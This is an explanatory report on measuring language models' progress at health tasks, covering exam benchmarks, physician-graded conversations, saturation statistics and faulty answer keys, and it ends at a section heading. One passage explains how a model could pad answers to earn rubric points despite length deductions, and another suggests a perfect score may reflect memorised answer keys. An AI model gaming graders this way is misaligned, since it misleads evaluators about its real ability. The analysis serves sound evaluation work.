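# Will language models keep improving at health tasks? The evidence and how to forecast it

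## What counts as a health task and what a score measures

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Patients ask such models about symptoms and medicines, and clinicians use them to draft notes, check prescriptions and think through diagnoses. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well the models do this work.

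Scores differ widely between benchmarks. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested a range of models in October 2026 on 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. The best model answered 96.86% correctly. Scores are much lower on HealthBench Professional, which consists of clinicians' queries to a chatbot. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 63.4% for the model of that name and between 52.1% and 60.9% for five others.

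The two numbers measure different things, so they can't settle whether a frontier model (one of the strongest available at a given date) is close to its limit in medicine or not much past halfway. The examination figure is the share of questions answered correctly. The conversation figure is a rubric score, the share of available points that an answer earns on a list of physicians' criteria, here with a deduction for length. A model that scores 63% may have given many sound answers that lost points for leaving out things a careful physician would have added, so the score doesn't mean that 37% of its answers were wrong.

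### How a language model is trained and how it answers

A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer's software feeds it text from books, web pages, journal articles and computer code, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns facts this way without anyone entering them by hand. For example, it learns that warfarin slows clotting because that fact makes sentences about warfarin easier to predict.

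Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which does not always produce a good answer to a question. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human raters, a second model trained to predict their preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a calculation is correct.

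A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but how well it does can depend on how long it works. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, such as listing possible diagnoses and then comparing each with the laboratory values. The model uses each step, along with the earlier text, to predict what comes next. The *MedQA* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, includes results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with and without this reasoning. The model scored 95.88% and took about 32 seconds with reasoning, compared with 93.16% and about 10 seconds without it.

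Developers can also connect a model to software tools, which makes it an agent. The model writes a request, such as a search for a patient's kidney tests, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from.

### Four kinds of health test

Multiple-choice exams are the cheapest health tests to run. Vals AI reproduces a MedQA question about a 27-year-old woman who has a genetic disease with a faulty chloride transporter, a history of chronic bronchitis, and a brother with similar infections and infertility. The examinee must choose which statement about a resulting vitamin deficiency is most likely true. The options are blood vessels growing into the cornea, a triad of neurological signs, a deficiency that raw eggs make worse, and a prolonged clotting time. The last option is correct because the disease is cystic fibrosis, which hampers the absorption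 of fat and therefore of vitamin K, and a lack of vitamin K slows clotting.

Reaching the answer takes knowledge and a short chain of inference. But the examiner has already done much of a doctor's work by picking out the relevant facts, leaving out most of the irrelevant ones and supplying four candidate answers, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Having the options seems to help models a lot. Xie, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence in medical education*, cite a study in which models' performance fell by 39.43% on average when they had to answer in their own words, a much larger drop than human examinees showed. That average covers a mix of models, and the strongest current ones may lose less. Freyer and colleagues chose MedQA because it allowed a controlled comparison, not as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

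In free-text conversations, the model has no answer options to choose from. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of models, gives an example in its *Healthcare & Medical Index*. The model must calculate a child's dose from the child's measurements, the prescriber's notes and the strength of the liquid medicine, then write instructions for the person giving it. Suppose the child weighs 12 kg, the prescriber wants 15 mg per kilogram and the bottle contains 24 mg per millilitre. The dose is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml. A physician grading the reply would look for that volume, the daily maximum, a warning about other products with the same ingredient, and perhaps a question about the weight if the parent had only guessed it. A reply with only the right volume would earn some of the points.

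HealthBench, the larger predecessor of HealthBench Professional, applies this sort of grading to 5,000 conversations, using 48,562 criteria. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations, and physicians then wrote the criteria for each. Most of these tests grade a single reply to a fixed transcript, so they don't show whether the parent understood the instructions or how the model would use the answer to a good question it asked. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) collected 388 health benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 and found only 79 that involved several rounds of interaction. Comparisons with doctors also need care because, as OpenAI itself cautioned, doctors don't typically write chat-style replies to medical questions (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*).

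Tasks that require a model to use tools to work with patient records resemble a clinician's work more closely. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agent works with de-identified patient records through the same kind of software interface that commercial hospital systems use. In a case of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, it has to find the patient's age and diagnoses, compute a standard stroke-risk score, decide whether a blood thinner is warranted and write up the plan. Other tasks call for a statin prescription in the right dose range or an order for a scan of the blood vessels, and a program then checks whether the order is in the record. The average task takes 27 tool calls, and an agent passes only if it meets every checkpoint. The best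 model completed 46% of the tasks in May 2026. By November, the best result reported by the InclusionMed Collaboration was 62%.

No patient is present in such a test, so the agent can't examine anyone or notice that a patient's story is inconsistent. A primary care doctor had also already framed the original clinical question. The score also depends heavily on the scoring rule, since an answer with no false statements can still omit the finding that mattered. Artificial Analysis grades answers about long medical records separately for accuracy and completeness. The best scores are 98.9% for accuracy and 64.8% for completeness, from different models.

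The remaining studies involve real clinicians or patients. Some compare a model's advice with that of doctors. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes one that compared second opinions from a model and from physicians in a hospital emergency department. The model matched or exceeded the physicians on text-based triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, but it had none of the cues available at the bedside.

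Other evaluations test models in working clinics. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarises a study in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics, where a model advised clinicians on their patients. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but actively harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, most often because the model suggested an inappropriate medicine or omitted a critical alternative diagnosis.

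Only studies like this can observe what happens to people. They are slow, so developers have often replaced the model by the time the results appear. Many are also too small to detect a change in rare outcomes. Their results depend on the clinic as well as the model, because good clinicians filter out bad advice that hurried ones may miss.

### Three claims inside "performance will keep improving"

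Someone who says that performance will keep improving may mean that scores on a fixed test will rise, that ability on new tasks of the same kind will rise, or that patients will fare better. These claims are easy to confuse, but scores can rise without any gain in ability on new tasks, and that ability can rise without patients faring better.

The cystic fibrosis question comes from MedQA, which has been public since 2020 and which Vals AI notes developers may have used in pretraining. A model trained on the question could pick "prolonged clotting time" from memory. That memory would not help if the same woman instead complained of poor sight at dusk, which suggests vitamin A deficiency. Memorization can therefore raise a model's test score without improving its ability, a problem usually called contamination. A score can also change with how a tester asks the question, as *Evaluation format,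 not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues for health chatbots that advise on how urgently someone needs care.

The phrase "of the same kind" also matters. In the five benchmarks that the InclusionMed Collaboration selected, 338 tasks had an identifiable country, which was the United States for 318 of them. None of the five mainly tests help for patients and the public. A model could improve on all five and we still wouldn't know whether it had become more useful to a patient in Lagos. Knowledge of medicines also doesn't guarantee a sound review of a patient's prescriptions. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined a model's reviews for 277 patients in north-west England. It traced fewer failures to gaps in drug knowledge than to reasoning about context, which accounted for most of them and included applying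 a standard guideline without adjusting it to the person.

A model can improve without patients faring any better. Suppose a model goes from getting 99% of new children's doses right to getting 99.9% right. In a hospital where a pharmacist already catches every wrong dose, the children receive the same medicine as before. Several steps separate a model's advice from a patient's outcome. In Kenya, clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of the cases where it appeared, or about 4.6% of all encounters, but follow-up confirmed no resulting harm to patients. Where people and procedures already keep a model's mistakes from harming patients, a better model may make little difference. Patients can also fare better without any change in scores, as might happen when a clinic with no specialist within reach adopts last year's model.

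Evidence is most plentiful for claims about test scores and scarcest for claims about health. New benchmark scores appear within days of a model's release, whereas a study of patients may take years. A forecast based on benchmark trends is therefore a forecast of test scores, and extending it to ability or to health requires a separate argument for each.

### Why percentage points mislead near the top

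The choice of unit can mislead a forecast of test scores. No score can exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must shrink as a model approaches that limit, however much the model improves. The error rate, which is 100% minus the score, can keep falling by the same proportion even as those gains shrink.

| Change in score | Points gained | Errors per 1,000 questions | Share of errors removed |
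|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 500 to 450 | 10% |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 100 to 50 | 50% |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 20 to 10 | 50% |

A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and so does a rise from 98% to 99%, but on a chart of the second rise the model seems to have stopped improving.

MedQA scores show how much this matters. *From Small to Large* (2026) gives a best score of 60.2% for 2022, 86.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, and 94.7% for the strongest 2026 model in its comparison. The score rose 25.9 points in the first year and 8.6 points over the next three, so the average yearly gain fell about ninefold. But the error rate fell by 65% in the first period and 62% in the second. Measured in halvings of the error rate per year, progress slowed only a little more than threefold.

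The better unit depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong answers its staff will face should count errors. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy removes five times as many errors as going from 98% to 99%. Someone asking whether the technology is still advancing learns more from the proportion of errors removed.

Proportional reductions in error can also mislead, because some of the remaining errors may come from faults in the test. The best model in the comparison by Freyer and colleagues missed 40 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers flagged 108 questions that may refer to an image the models never received, and answer keys can also be wrong. If 20 of the 40 misses came from faults like these, a new model that made half as many genuine errors would still miss 30 questions. Its measured errors would fall by only 25%, even though its genuine errors fell by 50%.

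Rubric scores are even harder to interpret. A rise from 60% to 80% halves the missing points, but those points might represent dangerous advice or a forgotten courtesy. Rubric scores also can't be compared directly with exam scores, because a reply can lose points without being wrong, and even an excellent reply may score well below 100% where physicians disagree about what a good one contains. GPT-6 Astra's 63.4% on clinicians' queries is close to the 60.2% that the best model scored on MedQA in 2022, but this doesn't show that models are four years further behind on conversations than on exams.

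## Examination scores and the meaning of saturation

Medical examinations provide the longest record of language models' progress on health tasks. Top scores on the best-known one, MedQA, rose quickly until the end of 2024 and have barely moved since. That could mean models have stopped improving, or only that the test can no longer show much further improvement.

### MedQA from 2022 to 2026

*From Small to Large* gives 60% as the human passing score on MedQA and 87% as an expert's score. The top result for 2022, 60.2%, came from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. The best model trained specifically for this kind of test scored only 50.3%. In 2023, Med-PaLM 2, Google's second medical model, scored 86.5%, just ahead of GPT-4's 86.1%.

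Developers then raised scores by changing how they used their models. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) lists 90.2% for GPT-4 with specialised prompts and 91.1% for Google's Med-Gemini. Med-Gemini answered each question several times and, where its answers disagreed, searched the web and tried again. The searches added almost four percentage points to its score.

The last big jump in MedQA scores came with o1, which OpenAI released at the end of 2024 and had trained to reason at length before answering. Vals AI recorded 96.52% for o1 and 88.16% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, so the error rate fell by 71%. When Vals AI last updated its leaderboard, in April 2026, o1 still ranked first, ahead of GPT 5.1 (96.38%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (96.37%), GPT 5 (96.32%) and GPT 5.4 (96.09%). Vals AI no longer tests new models on MedQA because it considers the benchmark saturated.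 The best model in the October 2026 comparison by Freyer and colleagues scored 96.86%, about a third of a point above o1, but on a different selection of MedQA questions.

The price of this accuracy has kept falling. Vals AI lists o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while GPT 5 Mini scored 96.06% and costs $0.25 and $2. Small models have improved too. Qwen 3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters and is small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, scored 91.9% in *From Small to Large*, well above GPT-4's result in 2023.

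One system has scored above the cluster at 96% to 97%. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering service for clinicians, released four models on 3 September 2026, and the strongest, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA (van Weelie 2026, *OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models*). TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes Darwin as a research preview open only to institutional partners, research collaborators and academic researchers. The company had earlier announced a perfect score on the US licensing examination, two years after its models scored 90% (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*). A perfect MedQA score is hard to interpret because some of the official answers are probably wrong.

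### Examinations in other countries

Scores have risen similarly elsewhere. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies covering ten examination systems. Average accuracy was 56.3% for GPT-3.5, 82.7% for GPT-4, 89.4% for GPT-4o and 95.4% for o1, although the o1 figure comes from only two studies. The studies used different questions, so some of the rise may reflect which examinations each model was tested on.

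*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) removed that uncertainty by giving successive models the same set of recent text-only questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66.16% and GPT-5.4 scored 98.30%, so the error rate fell from 33.84% to 1.70%, a twentyfold reduction in about three years. The study was a collaboration with the institute that sets the country's examinations. The institute restricts access to the questions, which makes contamination less likely than with MedQA.

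The same study found weaker results on questions with images, such as X-rays, tissue samples and diagrams. The gap was widest on the examination that students take after their second year, which mostly covers basic science.

| Test-taker | Text-only questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.63% | 97.31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.50% | 92.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.26% | 82.50% |
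| Average student | 71.21% | 64.27% |

All three models beat the average student on both text-only questions and questions with images. But images raised the students' error rate by only about a quarter, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 made errors more than twenty times as often with images as without. Such ratios exaggerate differences between models whose text-only error rates are close to zero, so Cirkel and colleagues advise against ranking models by them. Still, a score above 99% on text clearly didn't carry over to images. On the later clinical examination, the three models scored 4 to 7 points lower on questions with images than on text-only questions.

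Models and students also struggled with different text questions. GPT-5.4 scored 99.22% on the 128 second-year questions that at most 30% of students answered correctly. The researchers also collected 93 questions that at least two leading models had missed, and only 12 of these were among the 128. For the clinical examination, they had five models describe samples of the questions that were hard for students and of those that were hard for models. According to these descriptions, the questions that models tended to miss were mostly about choosing the right next step in a realistic situation, sometimes under legal or administrative rules. This was an informal exercise, but it suggests that the few remaining errors aren't spread evenly across medicine.

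Japan's record is similar. *Accuracy of ChatGPT on Medical Questions in the National Medical Licensing Examination* reports 2023 scores of 42.8% for GPT-3.5 and 81.5% for GPT-4. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) report in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* that GPT-4o had reached 89.2% by 2024. They then tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 13 more questions correctly than Grok-4, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant. All four did worse on questions with images, three of them significantly so. Grok-4 had the largest drop, from 97.1% on questions without images to 91.1% on questions with them.

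A Chinese study, *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026), found almost no progress between model generations. It tested newer models on the same 600 questions from the 2024 national examination that older models had answered about eleven months earlier. DeepSeek's score went from 92.0% with R1 to 91.0% with V3.2, and ChatGPT's went from 87.2% with GPT-4o to 89.3% with version 5.2. Neither change was statistically significant.

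The models may still have improved. With 600 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in ChatGPT's score runs from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 5.8, which would have removed almost half of GPT-4o's errors. The study can therefore rule out a gain as large as the one in Germany, but not a substantial improvement. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 94.7% on the 2025 examination, so its 91.0% on the 2024 examination may partly reflect that year's questions or their official answers. ChatGPT-5.2, however, scored 89.3% on both examinations.

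### Tests that flattened early

*From Small to Large* compares results on MedQA with results on MedMCQA and PubMedQA. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance examinations. In PubMedQA, the model reads a study's abstract and answers the study's question with yes, no or maybe. The table shows the best scores the paper lists for each period.

| Benchmark | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 | Human expert | Errors removed since 2023 |
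|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.2% | 86.5% | 94.7% | 87.0% | 60% |
| MedMCQA | 59.7% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 38% |
| PubMedQA | 78.2% | 81.2% | 81.6% | 78.0% | 2% |

The best models' error rate on MedQA fell by more than half in the three years after 2023. Someone who followed only PubMedQA would have concluded in 2023 that models had stopped getting better at medical questions.

Justen (2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found the same split. Scores had multiplied on some benchmarks and flattened on others, including PubMedQA. Since the same models produced both patterns, a flat line on one benchmark can't by itself show that models have stopped improving.

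PubMedQA no longer seems to reward the abilities that separate weak models from strong ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 77.8% on it, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, scored 78.0%. On MedQA, the same two models scored 67.5% and 94.7%. Both probably got most of the PubMedQA questions with clear answers right, and the rest probably depend on judgement calls or have doubtful official answers.

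### How to tell whether a benchmark is saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling, the score a perfect model could reach. This is stricter than common usage, in which people often call a benchmark saturated when its scores look high and close together. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when developers find a better method. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI V1, a set of abstract puzzles.

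The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human scores. If models outscore the average doctor but still differ measurably from one another, the benchmark remains useful for comparing them.

To test the first condition, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the test used other questions of the same kind:

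SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

Here s is the score as a fraction and n_eff is the effective number of questions. The standard error of the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, combines the uncertainty in both:

SE_gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁) / n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅) / n_eff )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalized range, R, from which the saturation index, S, follows:

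R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = exp(−R²)

When the five models tie exactly, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.70 when the gap is about 0.6 standard errors, and to 0.02 when the gap is 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high, and count a benchmark in either band as saturated.

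By default, Akhtar and colleagues set the effective number of questions to √n, the square root of the number of questions in the test. For MedQA's 1,273 questions, that is about 35.7.

Vals AI's top five scores run from 96.52% to 96.09%, so s₁ is 0.9652, s₅ is 0.9609 and the gap is 0.0043. The products s(1 − s) are 0.0336 and 0.0376, which sum to 0.0712. Dividing that sum by 35.7 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0447, or about 4.5 percentage points. R is then 0.0043 / 0.0447, or 0.096, and the index is 0.991, close to its maximum.

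With the full 1,273 questions, the standard error falls to 0.75 points and the index to 0.718, just inside the high band. But Vals AI drew 2,000 questions from MedQA, which lowers the index to 0.595. It also tested versions with racial stereotypes added.

| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | Saturation index | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √1,273 ≈ 35.7 | 4.47 points | 0.096 | 0.991 | Very high |
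| 1,273 | 0.75 points | 0.575 | 0.718 | High |
| 2,000 | 0.60 points | 0.721 | 0.595 | Moderate |

Using the square root of the number of questions treats a long examination as if it were very short. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If they used the full number, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors, and even trivial gaps between models would make them look unsaturated. But the square root also hides real differences. With an effective size of 35.7 questions, the gap between o1's 96.52% and GPT-4's 86.1% is only 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant, even though GPT-4 got four times as many questions wrong. With all 1,273 questions, the gap is 9.5 standard errors.

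Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 widely used text benchmarks from many fields and found that 29, nearly half, were saturated, 14 of them in the very high band. That count is rough because it depends on using the square root of n in the index. When they used the full n instead, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band. Using the full n can only lower a benchmark's index, so at most 29 would still count as saturated, and probably fewer.

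The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. Five models tied at 45% would get a high index, just as five tied at 96% do. We need separate evidence about a benchmark's ceiling to know whether it is saturated or progress has stalled.

### Why the ceiling can be below 100%

A model that always gives the medically correct answer will lose points wherever the official answer is wrong. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a question from another medical test, MedExQA, about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The official answer is the ninth nerve, but the fifth controls the chewing muscles.

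Other questions leave out information needed to answer them. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* found a MedQA question that refers to a missing "summary above". Some questions have two defensible answers. Official answers can also go out of date. If an answer was written when doctors widely recommended daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack in older adults, a model that follows current advice against starting it would be marked wrong.

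Google researchers estimated how common these faults are in MedQA while testing Med-Gemini. They had at least three US physicians answer each test question, judge the official answer and note any missing information. They then repeatedly drew committees of three from the physicians and counted a fault only when all three agreed. On average, 3.8% of the 1,273 questions (about 48) lacked necessary information, 2.9% (about 37) probably had a wrong official answer and 0.7% (about 9) were ambiguous.

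If 37 official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 97.1%. The best model in the comparison by Freyer and colleagues scored 96.86%, which is three questions lower. It may have made more than three real mistakes, because it could have matched some of the wrong official answers and missed sound questions elsewhere. But the gap between 96.86% and 100% overstates the room for improvement.

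A model can still score points on faulty questions. When the researchers removed the questions with missing information or wrong answers, Med-Gemini's accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8%. If the two groups don't overlap, they contain about 85 questions, and these figures imply that Med-Gemini missed about 16 of them, or nearly a fifth, compared with about 8% of the remaining questions. A model can often use the rest of the case to guess what a missing picture showed.

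The estimate also depends on how much agreement among physicians the researchers required to remove a question, so MedQA has no single correct ceiling. When they required only two of the three physicians to agree, they removed up to 20.9% of the test and accuracy rose to 92.9%.

Darwin's 100% is therefore difficult to interpret. A perfect score against the original answers means agreeing with all of them, including the 37 or so that the physicians rejected. The physicians may have been wrong about some of these, and a corrected set of answers would remove the problem. Otherwise, the last three points may reflect familiarity with the answer key more than better medical knowledge.

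Official examinations also contain faulty questions, but their organisers can remove them. German candidates can challenge a question, and expert committees decide whether it counts. These exclusions reduced the German study's questions by 2.5%, from 7,680 to 7,485, which is close to the estimated share of wrong answers in MedQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.31% on the remaining questions in the second-year examination, including those with images. Models can evidently score well above 97% when a test has fewer faults.

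Benchmarks whose answers come partly from software can have more serious problems. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, and found suspected faults in 40 of its 55 kinds of calculation. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin when extracting a value for the official answer. In another, the scoring code counted part of a coma score twice.

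Models can help find such errors. In *From Small to Large*, all twelve models in the main comparison missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions, or 3.5%. The researchers flagged those on which at least eight models chose the same "wrong" option. Such agreement is a good reason for a physician to check the question, but it doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

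### Do flat scores mean that models have stopped improving?

The argument that they do relies on several claims, the first being that scores are flat. The best MedQA scores have been broadly flat since the end of 2024, apart from Darwin. But the best MedMCQA score rose by about ten points between 2023 and 2026, so scores on medical examinations in general are not flat. Cheap and small models have also been improving on MedQA, narrowing the gap with the best models.

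The argument also assumes that a better model would have scored higher, but MedQA scores have little room left to rise. In the earlier example, where faults in the test caused half of the best model's misses, halving the genuine errors would be a large improvement in ability, yet it gained only 10 questions, or 0.8 percentage points.

The test would also need enough questions to detect that gain. With 1,273 questions, two models near 97% must differ by about 1.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant by the formula above. Detecting a gain of 0.8 points would take about 3,300 questions.

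The formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models answer the same questions. Comparing their answers question by question would be a better method. If the newer model gets 10 questions right that the older one missed, and misses 2 that the older one got right, the formula can't distinguish the net gain of 8 questions from noise. But if the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time. Testers who keep the answers to each question could therefore detect some improvements that can't be detected from the published averages.

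Even if MedQA scores did stop rising, that would only show a halt on four-option text questions. On PhysicianBench, which tests work with patient records, the best result rose by 16 points between May and November 2026, while top MedQA scores hardly changed. A harder examination can also reveal differences between models and leave them more room to improve. *MedXpertQA* (2025) lists o1 at 96.0% on MedQA but only 44.67% on its own expert-level questions, where GPT-4o scored 30.37%.

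Finally, scores may rise again after a pause. GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023, and GPT-4o scored between 84.4% and 88.2% in 2024, depending on the tester. In the summer of 2024, it would have been reasonable to conclude from these scores that general models had levelled off on medical questions. Within months, o1 made about 70% fewer errors.

Flat MedQA scores support the forecast that future models will gain little on MedQA, because there is little left to gain. Showing that models are still improving at other tasks requires evidence from those tasks. Convincing evidence that progress has stopped would be several generations of models scoring the same on a large test with carefully checked answers and plenty of room for higher scores. Among the examination studies, the Chinese one comes closest, but it compared only two pairs of models on 600 questions, and one of the newer models did better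 on the following year's exam.

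## Progress on health conversations graded by physicians' criteria

Health conversations leave models more room to improve than examinations do. The main test is HealthBench, which OpenAI launched in May 2025 after working with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Its 5,000 conversations average almost ten grading criteria each. OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, for clinicians' queries, and MentalHealthBench. Scores on the original test rose steeply until 2025 and have hardly moved since, while scores on HealthBench Professional climbed quickly in 2026. Both trends depend heavily on how the tester scores the answers.

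### How criteria become a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something a good answer should contain, and negative points penalise a fault. A language model, called the model judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, with no half marks. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the official score as the sum of the points for every criterion met, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available.

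In the earlier example, a 12 kg child needs 7.5 ml of a liquid medicine. Suppose a physician wrote six criteria for the reply to the parent, and a model's reply met three.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 7.5 ml | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| States the daily maximum | 7 | No | 0 |
| Warns about other products with the same ingredient | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks whether anyone has weighed the child recently | 4 | No | 0 |
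| Recommends an oral syringe instead of a kitchen spoon | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Suggests an extra dose if the fever lasts another hour | −8 | No | 0 |

The reply earns 19 of the 30 available points, or 63.3%, although everything in it is correct. If it had also suggested the extra dose, it would have scored 11/30, or 36.7%. A reply that met only the last criterion would score −8/30, or −26.7%.

The overall score is the average across conversations. Negative scores for individual conversations count toward this average, but testers report a negative average as zero. A published score of 0% can therefore mean that a model's penalties equaled or exceeded the points it earned, even if it met many criteria.

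Meeting minor criteria can also make up for missing an important one. Unless the physician had also written a penalty for a wrong dose, a reply that gave the wrong volume but met the other four positive criteria would score 20/30, or 66.7%, higher than the correct reply above. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls this kind of scoring compensatory and presents a Chinese benchmark that instead requires an answer to meet enough criteria to reach a threshold.

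### The deduction for long answers

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can gain points by adding material that the reader doesn't need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports scores with a length adjustment. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

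adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

Here s is the raw score as a fraction and ℓ is the length of the final answer in characters, not counting the model's reasoning. For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, or 1.47 percentage points per 500 characters.

A 5,000-character answer is 3,000 characters over the 2,000-character threshold. It loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters over, or 6 × 1.47 = 8.82 points, which would lower a raw score of 63.3% to 54.5%. The penalty is larger on the original HealthBench, where the same answer would lose 17.94 points, and on its Hard subset, where it would lose 23.52.

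The adjustment weakens the incentive to pad an answer but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model adds ten speculative sentences of 100 characters each to the reply about the child's medicine. The added length would lower its HealthBench Professional score by about 2.9 points. If just one of those sentences happened to be a question about the child's weight, it would earn 4 of the 30 available points, or 13.3 percentage points.

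The deduction can also unfairly penalize useful material. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system with several cooperating agents, notes that references and appendices can help a clinician check an answer without changing its substance. It recommends leaving them out of the length count and having clinicians test how answer quality varies with length, since the relationship may not be linear.

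### The original HealthBench since 2025

The Scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in the table below are not adjusted for length because OpenAI published them before it introduced the adjustment. The three 2026 models have both adjusted and unadjusted scores. HealthBench Hard is a subset of especially difficult conversations.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted |
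|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | – | 0.0% | – |
| o1 | 41.8% | – | 7.9% | – |
| o3 | 59.8% | – | 31.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 56.5% | 33.8% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6% | 57.0% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9% | 58.3% | 34.2% | 36.6% |

Raw scores rose by 27.8 points from GPT-4o to o3, which came out less than a year apart. Almost a year and a half after o3, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.9 points lower.

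This may be because answers got shorter, not because they got worse. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters. If o3's averaged 3,000, its length-adjusted score would be 53.8%, 4.5 points below GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. If o3's averaged 2,000, GPT-6 Astra would be 1.5 points behind. The early results don't include answer lengths, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. A different judge or different settings could also have shifted the scores.

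OpenAI's explanation is that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models. This is plausible because physicians write a separate list of criteria for each conversation. One physician might want a reply about a headache to mention caffeine, while another might want it to ask about sleep. The model has no information about which physician wrote the criteria, so it will miss some points regardless of its medical knowledge.

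Results on HealthBench Consensus, a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians validated, fit this explanation. Raw scores rose from 88.7% for GPT-4o to 92.8% for o3 and 95.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Models earn nearly all the points for criteria that physicians clearly agree on. But those criteria may just be easier to meet, so the comparison doesn't prove that the remaining points are mostly noise.

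HealthBench is saturated if its ceiling is around 60%, but if the ceiling is much higher, scores have only stagnated. Results on the Hard subset offer some evidence that models still have room to improve. GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score was 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's on that subset, but only 1.3 points higher on the full test.

### Faster gains on HealthBench Professional

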